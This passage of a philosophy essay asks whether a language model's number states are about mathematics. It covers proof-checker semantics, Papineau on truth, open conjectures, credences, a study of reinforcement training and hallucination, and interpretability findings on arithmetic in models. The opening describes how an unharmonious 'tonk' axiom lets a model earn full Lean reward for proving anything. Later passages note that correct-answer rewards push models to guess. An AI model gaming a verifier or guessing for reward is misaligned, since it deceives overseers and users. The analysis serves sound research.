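  Tonk.elim (Tonk.intro (rfl : 17 * 24 = 408))
```

The proof starts with the true equation 17 × 24 = 408, infers "17 × 24 = 408 tonk 17 × 24 = 406", and then infers the false equation 17 × 24 = 406. The kernel accepts it because each step follows a rule it has been given. The same two steps prove every statement, so a model trained with this kernel could get full reward for proving anything without learning any mathematics. Romero Rodríguez points out that tonk does this damage only in a logic that lets us chain inferences together, as Lean's does.

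The standard reply is that introduction and elimination rules must be in harmony, which means roughly that we can infer from a statement only what we needed to prove it. Prawitz made this precise with an inversion principle. Suppose we prove A, prove B, infer "A and B", and then infer A. The last two steps are a detour that we can delete, because we already had a proof of A. With tonk, we prove A, infer "A tonk B", and then infer B. We can't delete this detour, because we never had a proof of B.

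Elimination rules can also be too weak. If we could infer A from "A and B" but could not infer B, every detour would still be removable, but we would have lost B, which the introduction rule required us to prove. Murzi and Steinberger therefore describe a further test, in which the elimination rules must give us enough to prove the original statement again.

Lean builds harmony into its definitions. When a user defines a logical word by its introduction rules, Lean generates the elimination rule, so nobody can define tonk that way. But Lean also allows users to declare axioms, as in the example, and these need not be in harmony with anything. A developer who rewards proofs therefore needs to check which axioms the proofs use.

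Harmony may exclude the usual rules of classical logic as well as tonk, because they allow us to infer A from "not not A", which goes beyond what the standard introduction rule for "not" supports. Dummett and Prawitz took this as a reason to prefer constructive logic. Murzi and Steinberger answer that classical logic can also satisfy harmony if we give rules for both asserting and denying statements, an approach that Ian Rumfitt developed.

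Nuel Belnap proposed a different test in 1962. Under this test, as Hjortland and Standefer explain in *Inferentialism structure and conservativeness*, adding a logical word should not let us prove any statement that doesn't contain the word, unless we could already prove it. Tonk fails it because it lets us prove that 17 × 24 is 406.

Belnap's test is reasonable for logic, which shouldn't settle questions about other subjects. It is too strict for mathematics, where people add stronger axioms partly to prove new things about numbers. For example, Lean's assumptions about infinite sizes let it prove that ZF is consistent, which is equivalent to a statement about numbers that ZF can't prove. So tests designed for logical words don't justify Lean's mathematical assumptions, and a defender of the proof-based view has to justify them in some other way.

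### No single system contains every proof

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem makes it hard to equate proof in general with proof in Lean. If Lean is sound, its Gödel sentence is true, and the argument for this is good even though it can't be carried out in Lean. If Lean's proofs alone gave the sentence its meaning, it would be hard to say what this argument had established.

The answer is that proof is open-ended. Prawitz's definition fits this idea because it starts with candidate arguments that can contain any kind of step, then selects the ones we can justify. Adding the axiom that Lean is consistent lets us formalise an argument we already had reason to accept, without changing the meaning of the Gödel sentence.

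This answer protects the first premise of the argument for machine meaning but weakens the second. If "proof" means proof in Lean, the kernel fully enforces the conditions, but they leave out good mathematical arguments. Counting any argument that we could justify as a proof gives a better account of meaning, but the kernel then enforces only part of the conditions. No set of the kernel's verdicts could determine which kind of proof should be the standard for a model's states, much as no set of sums could determine that it should use plus and not quus.

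A defender can reply that people also learn what a proof is from a limited number of examples, yet come to accept arguments that go beyond the system in their textbooks. That is true, but it means that something besides the examples guides them. We could look for something similar in a model by testing whether it accepts the argument for Lean's Gödel sentence while predicting that the kernel will reject every proof of it. If it does, its idea of proof covers more than the kernel accepts, and it probably learned the wider idea from text.

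### Papineau's case against truth as proof

Even on an open-ended notion of proof, proofs need starting points. Papineau considers the view that mathematical truth is just provability. On this view, it is correct to say that there is no largest prime because recognised methods can prove it. Papineau objects that mathematicians prove theorems from axioms but don't prove the axioms. A proof seems to establish only that the theorem is true if the axioms are.

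If-thenism is the view that mathematical statements say only what follows from the axioms. On this view, "there is no largest prime" means that if there is a number 0, every number has a successor, and the other axioms hold, then there is no largest prime. This would suit a model trained on proofs very well, because the kernel checks exactly whether a conclusion follows from the axioms. The two models with opposite axioms about the continuum hypothesis would also both be right, since each would be claiming only what follows from its own axioms.

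Papineau replies that number theorists don't speak conditionally. They hold that 0 exists, that every number has a successor, and that there is therefore no largest prime. Someone might say that mathematicians *should* mean only the conditional claim, but he notes that this concedes his point, because if we have to change what mathematicians mean to make proof sufficient for truth, then what they mean now goes beyond what their proofs establish.

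A more ambitious response, which Papineau calls postulationism, is that axioms don't need proof because consistency is enough. In its more plausible version, a timeless realm already contains objects for every consistent set of axioms, including sets that nobody has thought of, so mathematicians don't create objects by writing axioms.

Papineau first considers the objection that mathematicians don't treat all axioms alike. They assert that 0 exists, but they treat the axioms for a group, a structure that many collections of objects share, as assumptions whose consequences are worth exploring. A postulationist can explain this difference by appealing only to categorical axioms, meaning those that describe a single structure. Dedekind's second-order axioms for the numbers are categorical, but the group axioms aren't. This restriction also deals with the axiom that Lean is inconsistent. That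 axiom is consistent if Lean is, but it is false of the ordinary numbers that the categorical axioms describe.

Papineau's main objection is that consistent stories are easy to make up. If everything that we can consistently and categorically suppose to exist did exist, Sherlock Holmes would seem to exist too. The postulationist can answer that Holmes is supposed to have lived in London, and we know that he didn't, whereas numbers aren't supposed to be anywhere. Papineau accepts that this gives us a reason to call Holmes a fiction, and that the reason doesn't apply to numbers. But it doesn't explain what mathematical existence is, beyond there being a good story about the objects. If mathematical existence is no more than that, numbers exist only in the sense that Holmes does.

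Papineau concludes that mathematical claims go beyond the grounds on which mathematicians make them, and he uses an idea of Ramsey's to explain how this is possible. Physicists observe only the effects of electrons, but they can talk about electrons by claiming that there are small particles with certain properties that cause those effects. In the same way, we can claim that there are objects with the properties of numbers. This relies on our general ability to say that something exists, which doesn't depend on our ability to prove mathematical theorems. Papineau is led to fictionalism because perhaps we shouldn't believe claims that go beyond our evidence.

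### What a defender can answer

A defender can start with simple arithmetic, which seems to need no axioms about numbers. We can read "2 + 3 = 5" as saying that if there are two things of one kind and three of another, and nothing is of both kinds, then there are five things of one kind or the other. This is a truth of logic, and "17 × 24 = 408" has a similar reading about 17 separate groups of 24 things. Papineau finds this reading plausible for simple arithmetic but thinks it fails for statements such as "there is no largest prime", whose logical version is extremely complicated. We also count numbers themselves, which requires a higher level of logic than counting physical objects. "2 + 3 = 5" would then have a different hidden meaning at each level, although it seems to have only one.

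A better answer for Lean is that the basic facts about numbers follow from rules, not from unproved assumptions. Lean defines the natural numbers by two introduction rules: 0 is a number, and the successor of any number is a number. From these it generates an elimination rule, which gives the principle of induction. Using these rules, we can prove that 0 isn't the successor of anything and that different numbers have different successors. If-thenism is then unnecessary, because a theorem about primes isn't conditional on unproved axioms about numbers.

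Papineau's objection to postulationism still applies, since a definition doesn't normally guarantee that anything satisfies it. Defining electrons as small particles that orbit the nuclei of atoms doesn't prove that there are any. The defender has to say that existence in mathematics is different, and that "some number has this property" means only that we can construct one. Papineau calls a move of this kind ad hoc, and adds that the defender would still have to explain why this sort of existence is more than fictional.

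I think the defender can give part of that explanation. Once we have the rules for multiplication, nobody can decide that 7 × 7 is 50, whereas Arthur Conan Doyle could have decided in any story that Holmes had moved house. We also actually produce 7 and check that its square is 49. But Papineau could reply that we chose the rules as freely as Doyle chose his plots. The explanation also gives no support to Lean's axiom of choice, which asserts that there are objects we have no way of constructing.

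The defender's strongest option is to give up the claim that truth is the same as proof. Murzi and Steinberger note that a theory of inference can explain how a statement gets its truth condition without replacing truth conditions with proof conditions. For example, suppose the rules for "and" never lead from truths to a falsehood. If A and B are both true, the introduction rule ensures that "A and B" is true. If "A and B" is true, the elimination rules ensure that A and B are both true. So the rules and the assumption that they preserve truth together imply that "A and B" is true exactly when A and B are both true.

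This weaker view allows a mathematical statement to be true without a proof, so Papineau's arguments about axioms don't refute it. It still leaves a gap between Lean's verdicts and mathematical truth, and the rules for "every number" don't exclude nonstandard numbers on their own. But on this view, a model that follows the rules itself could have states about mathematics and not only about its checker, and those states could be true or false even where the kernel will never give a verdict.

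## Beliefs about open conjectures and unprovable statements

If a mathematical statement can be true without a proof, then people and models can have true beliefs that no checker will confirm. These beliefs are hard to account for in success semantics, which derives a belief's truth condition from the difference its truth makes to whether actions succeed. A tiler who is right about 17 × 24 can order the right number of tiles, but it is harder to say what anyone gains by being right about a statement that nobody can settle.

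We may be unable to settle a statement for three different reasons. Some statements are open because nobody has found a proof or a counterexample. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is one of these, although computers have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸. Other statements can't be proved in a particular system. If Lean is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, and it can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis. Still others could be settled by a calculation that is too long to carry out. An example is the belief that the digit of pi at position 10¹⁰⁰ is 7. Known methods need roughly 10¹⁰⁰ steps or more, so a machine that did 10¹⁸ steps a second would take at least about 10⁸² seconds. The universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

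| Claim | What would show that it is true | What would show that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Goldbach's conjecture | A proof | An even number that isn't the sum of two primes |
| Lean is consistent | An argument from assumptions that Lean can't prove | A Lean proof of 0 = 1 |
| The continuum hypothesis | New axioms, if anything | New axioms, if anything |
| The distant digit of pi is 7 | A calculation of about 10¹⁰⁰ steps | The same calculation |

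A lack of evidence isn't itself the problem, because Papineau's theory can allow truths that nobody has any evidence for. He argues that a belief's truth condition depends on the belief's results and not on its causes, so people may form a belief in circumstances quite unlike those that make it true. Humans are bad at judging sizes under water, for example, and a whole community could be wrong about something nearly all the time. But his theory does need some result that depends on whether the belief is true.

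### An unproved hypothesis that people can act on

Some open conjectures affect results. The generalised Riemann hypothesis is about a family of functions, but it is equivalent to a claim about prime numbers. Apart from 2 and 5, every prime ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9. The hypothesis implies that, among the primes up to any given number, the sizes of these four groups differ by not much more than the square root of that number. It implies the same for the remainders left by any other divisor. The ordinary Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge's Lean proof covers, is a special case about the primes as a whole, and it isn't known to be enough for what follows.

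In 1976 Gary Miller used the generalised hypothesis in a test of whether an odd number *n* is prime:

1. Write *n* − 1 as 2ˢ × *d*, where *d* is odd.
2. Choose a smaller number *a*, called the base, and find the remainder when *n* divides *a*ᵈ. Square this remainder and reduce it by *n* again, *s* − 1 times in all.
3. If *n* is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is *n* − 1. If neither happens, *n* is composite.

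Since 90 = 2 × 45, the Miller–Rabin test of 91 checks only one remainder for each base, which is the remainder when the base's 45th power is divided by 91. Base 2 gives 57, which shows that 91 = 7 × 13 is composite. Base 9 gives 1, as it might for a prime, so a single base can mislead us. But if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds, every odd composite number *n* has a base no larger than 2(ln *n*)² that shows it is composite, as Eric Bach proved in 1990. For a 100-digit number, ln *n* is at most about 230.3, so the bound is about 106,000. If the hypothesis holds, an odd 100-digit number that passes with every base up to that bound must be prime.

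An engineer who needs a 100-digit prime for an encryption key could run this test and use the number if it passes. If the hypothesis is false, the number might be composite, and messages encrypted with the key could decrypt to gibberish. In practice, engineers test the number with a few dozen random bases, since a composite number has less than one chance in 10²⁴ of passing 40 of them. Other methods certify primes without any unproved hypothesis. The theory requires only that someone could rely on the hypothesis, even though nobody has to.

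The engineer's success determines less of the belief's content than it first seems to. A single key works if one number isn't a composite that passes the test, and all such keys work if every odd composite number has a small base that exposes it. Both conditions are weaker than the hypothesis, which could be false even if no composite number ever passed the test. If people used the belief only for this purpose, success semantics would give it the weaker truth condition, so they would believe something weaker than the hypothesis they state. Other uses narrow this gap. For example, someone who relies on the hypothesis to estimate how many primes leave each remainder, for any divisor and however far we count, will always succeed only if the hypothesis is true.

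A model in training has even fewer uses for the hypothesis. Mathematicians have shown that the 13 primes up to 41 are enough as bases for numbers below about 3.3 × 10²⁴, whether or not the hypothesis holds. A model that learns to answer "Is *n* prime?" in this range can therefore earn every reward even if the hypothesis is false. In Lean, it can earn a reward for proving that *n* is prime *if* the hypothesis holds, but this reward doesn't depend on the hypothesis being true either.

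The example helps with some of the other claims in the table more than others. Goldbach's conjecture has at least a contrived use, since a program that splits even numbers into two primes would find no answer for an exception. Anyone who trusts a Lean proof of a statement like Goldbach's relies on the belief that Lean is consistent. The continuum hypothesis makes no difference to arithmetic, so no encryption key depends on it. The claim about the distant digit of pi has consequences, such as whether the digit is odd, but checking them is as infeasible as computing the digit itself.

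### What would happen if someone acted on the belief

On Papineau's analysis, a belief's truth condition is what would guarantee success if an agent acted on it, so a belief can have a truth condition even if nobody ever acts on it. He mentions beliefs about the farther reaches of the universe and the distant past, which can make no difference to what we do even when they are true. The belief that it rained on a certain hill a million years ago is useless now, but a traveller on the hill at the time would have needed a coat.

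This works fairly well for Goldbach's conjecture. Someone might rely on the splitting program for one even number after another. Each run depends on a single number, so the condition that guarantees success in every possible run is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A bet on the conjecture is a worse test, because somebody has to decide when to pay. If a bookmaker pays out on a published proof, then a published proof guarantees the winnings, which leads back to the checker reading.

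Suppose an answer key listed the distant digit. Nobody could compile such a key in our universe, but a compiler with enough time and memory who made no mistakes would list whatever digit the calculation produced, so answering "7" would succeed if the digit is 7. Appealing to the mathematical fact here is not circular, because success semantics has to explain which condition makes a belief true, not why the condition holds. But this situation is much more remote than the traveller's. It requires a universe that lasts longer or can compute more than ours, and a sceptic can fairly ask why that should bear on what somebody believes now.

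A similar idealisation covers Lean's consistency, if we imagine someone relying on every possible Lean proof. This idealisation doesn't help with the continuum hypothesis, which is about collections of real numbers. Even a computer that could finish infinitely many steps, and so check every whole number, wouldn't settle it. We could imagine a being that inspects every collection of real numbers, but people dispute whether "every collection" has a definite meaning.

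### Concepts that earn their content elsewhere

Papineau's compositional reply, which he uses for the belief that there are no agents, does not rely on imaginary computers. The concepts "even", "prime" and "sum" get their content from beliefs that do affect results, and Goldbach's conjecture combines these concepts. Likewise, we learn what a digit of pi is from the early digits, learn what large numbers are from arithmetic, and combine the two.

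The reply assumes that concepts that work separately also work in combination, but they don't always. Wittgenstein's example was "It is five o'clock on the sun". We understand "five o'clock" and "on the sun", but our way of telling the time depends on the sun's position in the sky, so it gives no result there. A combination has a truth condition only if the rules for its parts cover the new case.

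Verified answers do give truth conditions to a belief about a distant digit of pi. The procedure that gives the tenth digit would also give the one at position 10¹⁰⁰ if we let it run. A follower of Kripke can define a rival to pi whose digits all become 0 after a point no computer will reach, but the earlier replies about mechanisms apply to this rival as they did to quus. For Goldbach's conjecture, the rules cover each even number, and the remaining question is whether "every" ranges over the ordinary numbers alone. The claim that Lean is consistent raises the same question because it is about every proof. The continuum hypothesis is harder. The concepts of a set, a real number and a pairing get their content from results such as Cantor's theorem that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. All of those results are compatible with both the hypothesis and its negation, so they don't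 show how the rules apply to it.

The digit that no computer will ever reach is therefore the easiest case for the compositional reply, which seems the best of the four for arithmetic. For a trained model, this reply assumes that the state that stands for "prime" in rewarded problems is the same one the model uses when it considers Goldbach's conjecture. Researchers could test this by altering the state and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes in both settings.

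### General beliefs as rules for judging

Ramsey came to a more radical view of general statements. In the 1920s he at first treated "All men are mortal" as an infinitely long conjunction: this man is mortal, that man is mortal, and so on. By 1929 he had changed his mind and denied that such statements are genuine propositions (Holton and Price 2003, *Ramsey on Saying and Whistling*). *Epilogue*, a later chapter on his pragmatism, quotes his remark that "if it isn't a conjunction, it isn't a proposition at all". In *General Propositions and Causality*, Ramsey takes laws of nature to be rules for making judgements, so someone who holds that all Fs are Gs is ready to judge any F they come across to be a G.

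On this view, to believe Goldbach's conjecture is to be ready to treat any even number above 2 as the sum of two primes. This suits success semantics because we can check the resulting judgements one at a time. It also suits neural networks, which certainly have dispositions to judge particular cases. People with opposed rules can also disagree. *Ryle on Hypotheticals* (2022) points out that when they meet a particular F, one can be right that it is a G and the other wrong.

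But somebody who rejects Goldbach's conjecture thinks that there is an exception somewhere, which gives them no rule for judging the next even number they meet. They don't follow the opposite rule of treating every even number as *not* the sum of two primes, since they know that 4 = 2 + 2. Conditional theorems are another difficulty. Miller's test rests on a theorem of the form "if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds, then every odd composite number has a small exposing base". A habit of judging can't be the "if" part of a theorem, but Lean handles the hypothesis like any other statement.

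Ramsey's view also works for some beliefs other than Goldbach's conjecture but not for others. It gives a good account of the belief that Lean is consistent, as a readiness to treat any Lean proof as a proof of something other than 0 = 1. It doesn't help with the distant digit of pi, because a claim about one digit isn't general. The continuum hypothesis becomes the rule of treating any infinite set of real numbers as the size of either the whole numbers or the real numbers. Mathematicians have proved that this rule is correct for the Borel sets, which include nearly every set of real numbers that comes up in practice. Someone who accepts the hypothesis and someone who doubts it will therefore agree about almost all the sets they meet, so the rule doesn't capture their disagreement.

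### Restricting the theory to simple states

The remaining option is to stop applying success semantics to such beliefs. Ramsey meant his proposal for simple cases like the chicken's, and Nanay limits it to what he calls pragmatic representations, the states that immediately guide bodily action. To pick up an apple, we must represent its location, size and weight. On his account, the content of that representation is the condition that makes the grasp more likely to succeed, whatever else is going on in our minds.

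Nanay distinguishes these states from beliefs with an experiment found in science museums. People put on goggles that shift everything to the left and throw a basketball at a basket. They miss at first, then learn to hit it. When they take the goggles off, they miss again until they readjust. Throughout, they see the basket in front of them and believe it is there, so the state that changes must be something other than a belief.

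Nanay's restriction excludes all beliefs about open conjectures and unprovable statements, and it also excludes beliefs about simple products like 17 × 24. The nearest thing in a language model to the states Nanay's theory covers might be whatever makes the model put its answer inside a box. That state raises the chance of reward whatever the model takes the product to be, so the theory would give content to the state behind the formatting but not to the model's mathematical beliefs. Nanay accepts that other theories must explain more complex states. A theory that ties meaning to proof could explain mathematical beliefs, but it would have to deny that a statement can be true without a proof or else settle for something weaker.

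### What a 90% credence answers to

Mathematicians are more likely to be, say, 90% confident in a conjecture than to believe or disbelieve it outright. Papineau advises fixing a belief's truth condition from cases where someone holds it fully, then applying the same condition when they are less sure.

Tang (2014), in *Success Semantics and Partial Belief*, argues that this kind of reply is unsatisfactory. In his example, Ida is 50% confident in some claim *p* and accepts a free bet that pays $500 if *p* is false. Her action succeeds if *p* is false, although the state behind it is supposed to be a partial belief that *p*. The defender says we should ask what would guarantee success if she believed *p* fully. One difficulty is that being 50% confident in *p* normally goes with being 50% confident in its negation, so it isn't obvious which full belief should replace her partial one.

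We might instead match credences to objective probabilities, so that a 90% credence in rain is right when the chance of rain is 90%. Tang (2014), in *Intentionality and partial belief*, finds that repairs of this sort face problems, which look especially serious for mathematics. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, it couldn't have been false, so its chance is 1, and otherwise its chance is 0. A 90% credence in it therefore can't match its chance. Ordinary probability theory also gives every necessary truth a probability of 1, so it seems to count the mathematician's 90% credence as incoherent even if the conjecture is true.

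We can score a credence in a conjecture by the square of its distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. If the conjecture is true, a 90% credence has a penalty of 0.01 and a 50% credence a penalty of 0.25. If it is false, the penalties are 0.81 and 0.25. One of these pairs applies even if nobody ever finds out which, so the truth determines how accurate the credence is without any bet being settled. But the truth alone can't make 90% the right credence, because complete confidence in the right answer would always score better.

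The probability a person assigns to an open conjecture should also depend on evidence. For Goldbach's conjecture, there are 2 ways to write 10 as the sum of two primes, 6 ways for 100 and 28 for 1,000. The number of ways tends to keep growing, which makes a large exception seem unlikely. The person's track record matters too, since about nine in ten of the claims they hold at 90% should be true. We can measure this only on settled claims, which aren't a fair sample because a false conjecture with a small counterexample doesn't stay open for long.

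The reasonable credence that the distant digit of pi is 7 is 10%, because the digits computed so far come up about equally often and we have no reason to favour any of them at that position. Someone who is 90% confident in 7 is making a mistake, even though no one will ever be able to check the digit. A credence in the continuum hypothesis may not even have a defined score, since the hypothesis may have no definite truth value to score it against.

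Verified reward handles uncertainty much more crudely. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a model with a 1% chance of guessing correctly earns more on average by guessing than by admitting it doesn't know.

### How models treat questions without answers

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured the effect of this incentive in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 contest problems with rewards for correct answers, then tested them on unanswerable questions with an instruction to box "I don't know" if they didn't know. On one set of unanswerable word problems, an instruction-tuned Qwen model declined 30% of the time before this training and 8% afterwards.

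In one question from Shi and colleagues, someone writes a set of consecutive positive numbers on a blackboard and erases one, leaving an average of 35 7/17. In the original problem, the numbers start at 1 and the erased number is 7, but they removed the starting number. The trained model assumed that there were 18 numbers and gave 37 as its final answer. That answer fits if the numbers run from 27 to 44, but 7 also fits, so the altered question has no single answer.

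They then replaced 10% of the training problems with altered ones like this and rewarded only the answer "I don't know" on those. The table shows how often the models declined the unanswerable word problems and how accurately they answered 40 ordinary contest questions from 2023.

| Model | Declined, standard training | Declined, mixed training | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, mixed training |
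|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 57% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 15% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 57% | 47% |

Three of the models changed a great deal and lost a modest amount of accuracy, with smaller losses on most of the larger tests. The smallest model didn't often decline to answer unless unanswerable problems made up at least 30% of its training.

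Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge. Their main evidence is that the models also learned to decline factual questions such as where all aliens live. The instruction-tuned Qwen model declined these 99% of the time after mixed training, compared with 9% after standard training. But all the answerable questions in their tests were mathematical, so a model that had learned to decline anything outside mathematics would get the same score. Two of the researchers also checked a sample of the altered problems and found that only about 87% were properly altered, so the models were probably sometimes rewarded for saying "I don't know" to questions that had an answer.

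"I don't know" covers quite different situations. The blackboard question has no single answer, the distant digit of pi has an answer that nobody can compute, and Goldbach's conjecture has one that somebody might find next year. Rewarding "I don't know" teaches a model to say it in all three cases but not to tell them apart. A false claim calls for an objection instead, and MathArena's test with altered theorems showed that models still differ widely in how often they object.

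### Open problems that AI systems settled in 2026

A belief about an open problem can be checked once somebody solves the problem, and AI systems solved open problems far more often in 2026. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, written by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. People have to check the others, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most to prove correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which we would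 need to judge how much confidence its claims deserve.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated one manuscript's argument and a construction that two others relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* adds that OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

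A Lean proof doesn't always settle the question people were asking. In September OpenAI's model produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in about 88 hours, and formalisation and checking took another 17. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, in which case the kernel has checked only one.

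OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense. Proving this is part of another million-dollar prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, objects that the Lean code released later establishes only a weak kind of existence, which the official problem statement excludes. If that is right, the Lean kernel checked the proof correctly, but its result does not settle whether a belief about the prize problem is true.

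These episodes count against any version of success semantics that makes a belief's content depend on the checks available at the time. The three withdrawn manuscripts appeared to settle their questions on 6 October but no longer did on 7 October. Someone who had believed one of the claims for years didn't believe something different for that one day. The October release also included a claim that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This claim follows from the proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November, whether or not OpenAI's own argument was sound. Its truth condition was the same in October, when its supporters had only OpenAI's manuscript to rely on.

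The strongest example of an open conjecture that guided action may be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis sets a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain logic problem, and computer scientists had long assumed it was true. They used it to argue that other problems have no fast algorithm either, which is a reason not to spend years looking for one. OpenAI said on 26 October that its model had disproved the hypothesis, and released the output for experts to examine. If the disproof is correct, some decisions not to look rested on a false belief, and researchers may have missed faster algorithms as a result.

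## Whether number representations that mirror arithmetic are thereby about numbers

A belief about an open conjecture takes its content from simpler concepts such as "sum" and "prime", so we also need to explain how those concepts get theirs. Success semantics explains content by what a state leads a system to do, while another approach explains it by how the system's states relate to one another. A street map is about a particular town partly because distances on the paper match distances between the streets. A network's number states might be about numbers for a similar reason, if the way the network combines them matches arithmetic.

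### When a matching structure is a representation

A slide rule gives each number a length, and multiplying a number by ten always adds the same amount to its length. If that amount is 10 cm, then 17 is at 12.3 cm and 24 is at 13.8 cm. Laying the two lengths end to end gives 26.1 cm, which is the position of 408, the product of 17 and 24.

More generally, let *m* be a mapping from a system's states to numbers, and let ⊕ be an operation that the system performs on its states. The states mirror multiplication if, for any two states *s* and *t*,

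*m*(*s* ⊕ *t*) = *m*(*s*) × *m*(*t*).

Number representations mirror multiplication if R(a) ⊕ R(b) = R(a × b), where R(a) is the state that represents a and ⊕ is an operation on states. They mirror addition if the same equation holds with a plus sign on the right. On a slide rule, the states are lengths and ⊕ is laying them end to end.

Matches of this kind are easy to find, so philosophers who favour the approach add a condition about use. As Millière and Buckner explain, Nicholas Shea's 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science* requires that the system exploit the match, meaning that its success at its task depends on the match. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski similarly require the resemblance itself to make a difference, so that disrupting it would impair the system's performance. A structural representation is a set of states whose relations mirror those among the things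 represented, and which the system uses because of that mirroring.

### Adding on a clock

Arithmetic modulo 7 keeps only the remainder after division by 7, so 3 + 5 gives 1, because 8 is one more than 7. We can do these sums on a clock face with seven positions, where each number *a* from 0 to 6 sits at *a* × 360/7 degrees. This puts 1 at about 51.4°, 3 at 154.3° and 5 at 257.1°. Adding the angles for 3 and 5 gives 411.4°, a full turn plus 51.4°, so the hand points to 1.

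A network can do the same with ordinary multiplication and addition if it stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, because

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

For 3 and 5, the right-hand side is (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97), or about 0.62, which is the cosine of 51.4°.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, had learned this method on its own. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) recount in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* that the network trained on 30% of the possible sums modulo 113 and eventually got the other 70% right. The network put the numbers on several circles at once and moved around each at a different speed. On any one circle, some wrong answers lie close to the right one, but only the right answer gets full support from every circle. Other small networks trained on modular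 addition have learned a different method, called the Pizza algorithm.

Riemenschneider and Frank trained similar networks and then removed the circular part of their internal activity. Accuracy fell by at least 96 percentage points in every network. The networks therefore use their circles, and the circles are structural representations of something.

### What researchers have found in large models

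In 2024 Tianyi Zhou and colleagues found that language models also use repeating patterns to handle numbers, even though they learn mostly from text and seldom need remainders modulo 113. According to *Close enough?* (2026), some parts of the models use slow waves to estimate the size of an answer, while others use fast waves to find remainders, such as whether the answer is odd or even.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described the pattern in more detail. They gave three open models all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and the models got between 77% and 98% right. The models' internal state for a number fitted a combination of a straight line and four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

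To test whether the models use the helix, they recorded a model's state for the first number in a sum, such as the 17 in 17 + 24. They then gave the model a sum with a different first number, replaced that number's state with either the recorded state or an approximation of it, and measured how much the model's score for 41 rose. In GPT-J, inserting the whole recorded state raised the score by at most 8.3. A helix described by nine values raised it by 7.2, and a smooth curve described by nine values raised it by 3.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect.

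Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the sum through GPT-J's 28 layers. Early on, the model copies both numbers' positions on the helix to the end of the sum. Layers 14 to 18 build the answer's position, and later layers turn it into a number. They couldn't isolate the calculation that combines the two positions, so the claim that the model rotates one by the other is an inference. The helix also explained less of some other tasks. For multiplying by 1.5, it did worse than a general-purpose summary of the model's internal state with the same number of values.

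The helix needs its straight line because circles represent only remainders. On circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, 408 has the same position as 8, 108 and 308. A network with only these circles would represent a number's remainder after division by 100, so its belief that 17 × 24 is 408 would be the same as a belief that it is 308. A rough estimate of size removes the ambiguity, since 408 is the only number between 360 and 450 that leaves a remainder of 8.

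### One method or many tricks

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied two of the same models and two from the Llama 3 family, and found no single method behind their arithmetic. They traced it to about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, then plotted which problems activated each neuron. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to other simple patterns, such as one of the numbers in the problem falling within a certain range. Each slightly raises the score of the correct answer, 158, and together they raise it enough for the model to choose it. The researchers matched 91% of the most important neurons to patterns like these and called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

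*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to a review of the paper, the model adds with something like a lookup table. One internal feature becomes active when the two numbers end in 6 and 9 and promotes answers ending in 5, which helps with 36 + 59 = 95.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A feature that promotes answers ending in 5 is a heuristic, but it also marks one position on a circle that repeats every ten numbers. Nikankin and colleagues accept that repeating patterns are part of the mechanism, but not all of it. The disagreement is over whether the parts make up one general procedure. This affects the reply to the sceptic about plus and quus, which was strongest for a network with a single procedure. Millière and Buckner describe a similar finding about the Othello network, whose states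 for the board seem to depend on many local rules that sometimes conflict.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found support for both descriptions in Llama-3.1-8B. In one layer, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, do most of the adding. They form groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, and each group computes the answer's position on its own circle. Switching off these 28 neurons cut accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off every other neuron in the layer left it at 86%. The groups are separate, but they do the same job for every sum, which is more like a procedure than a collection of tricks.

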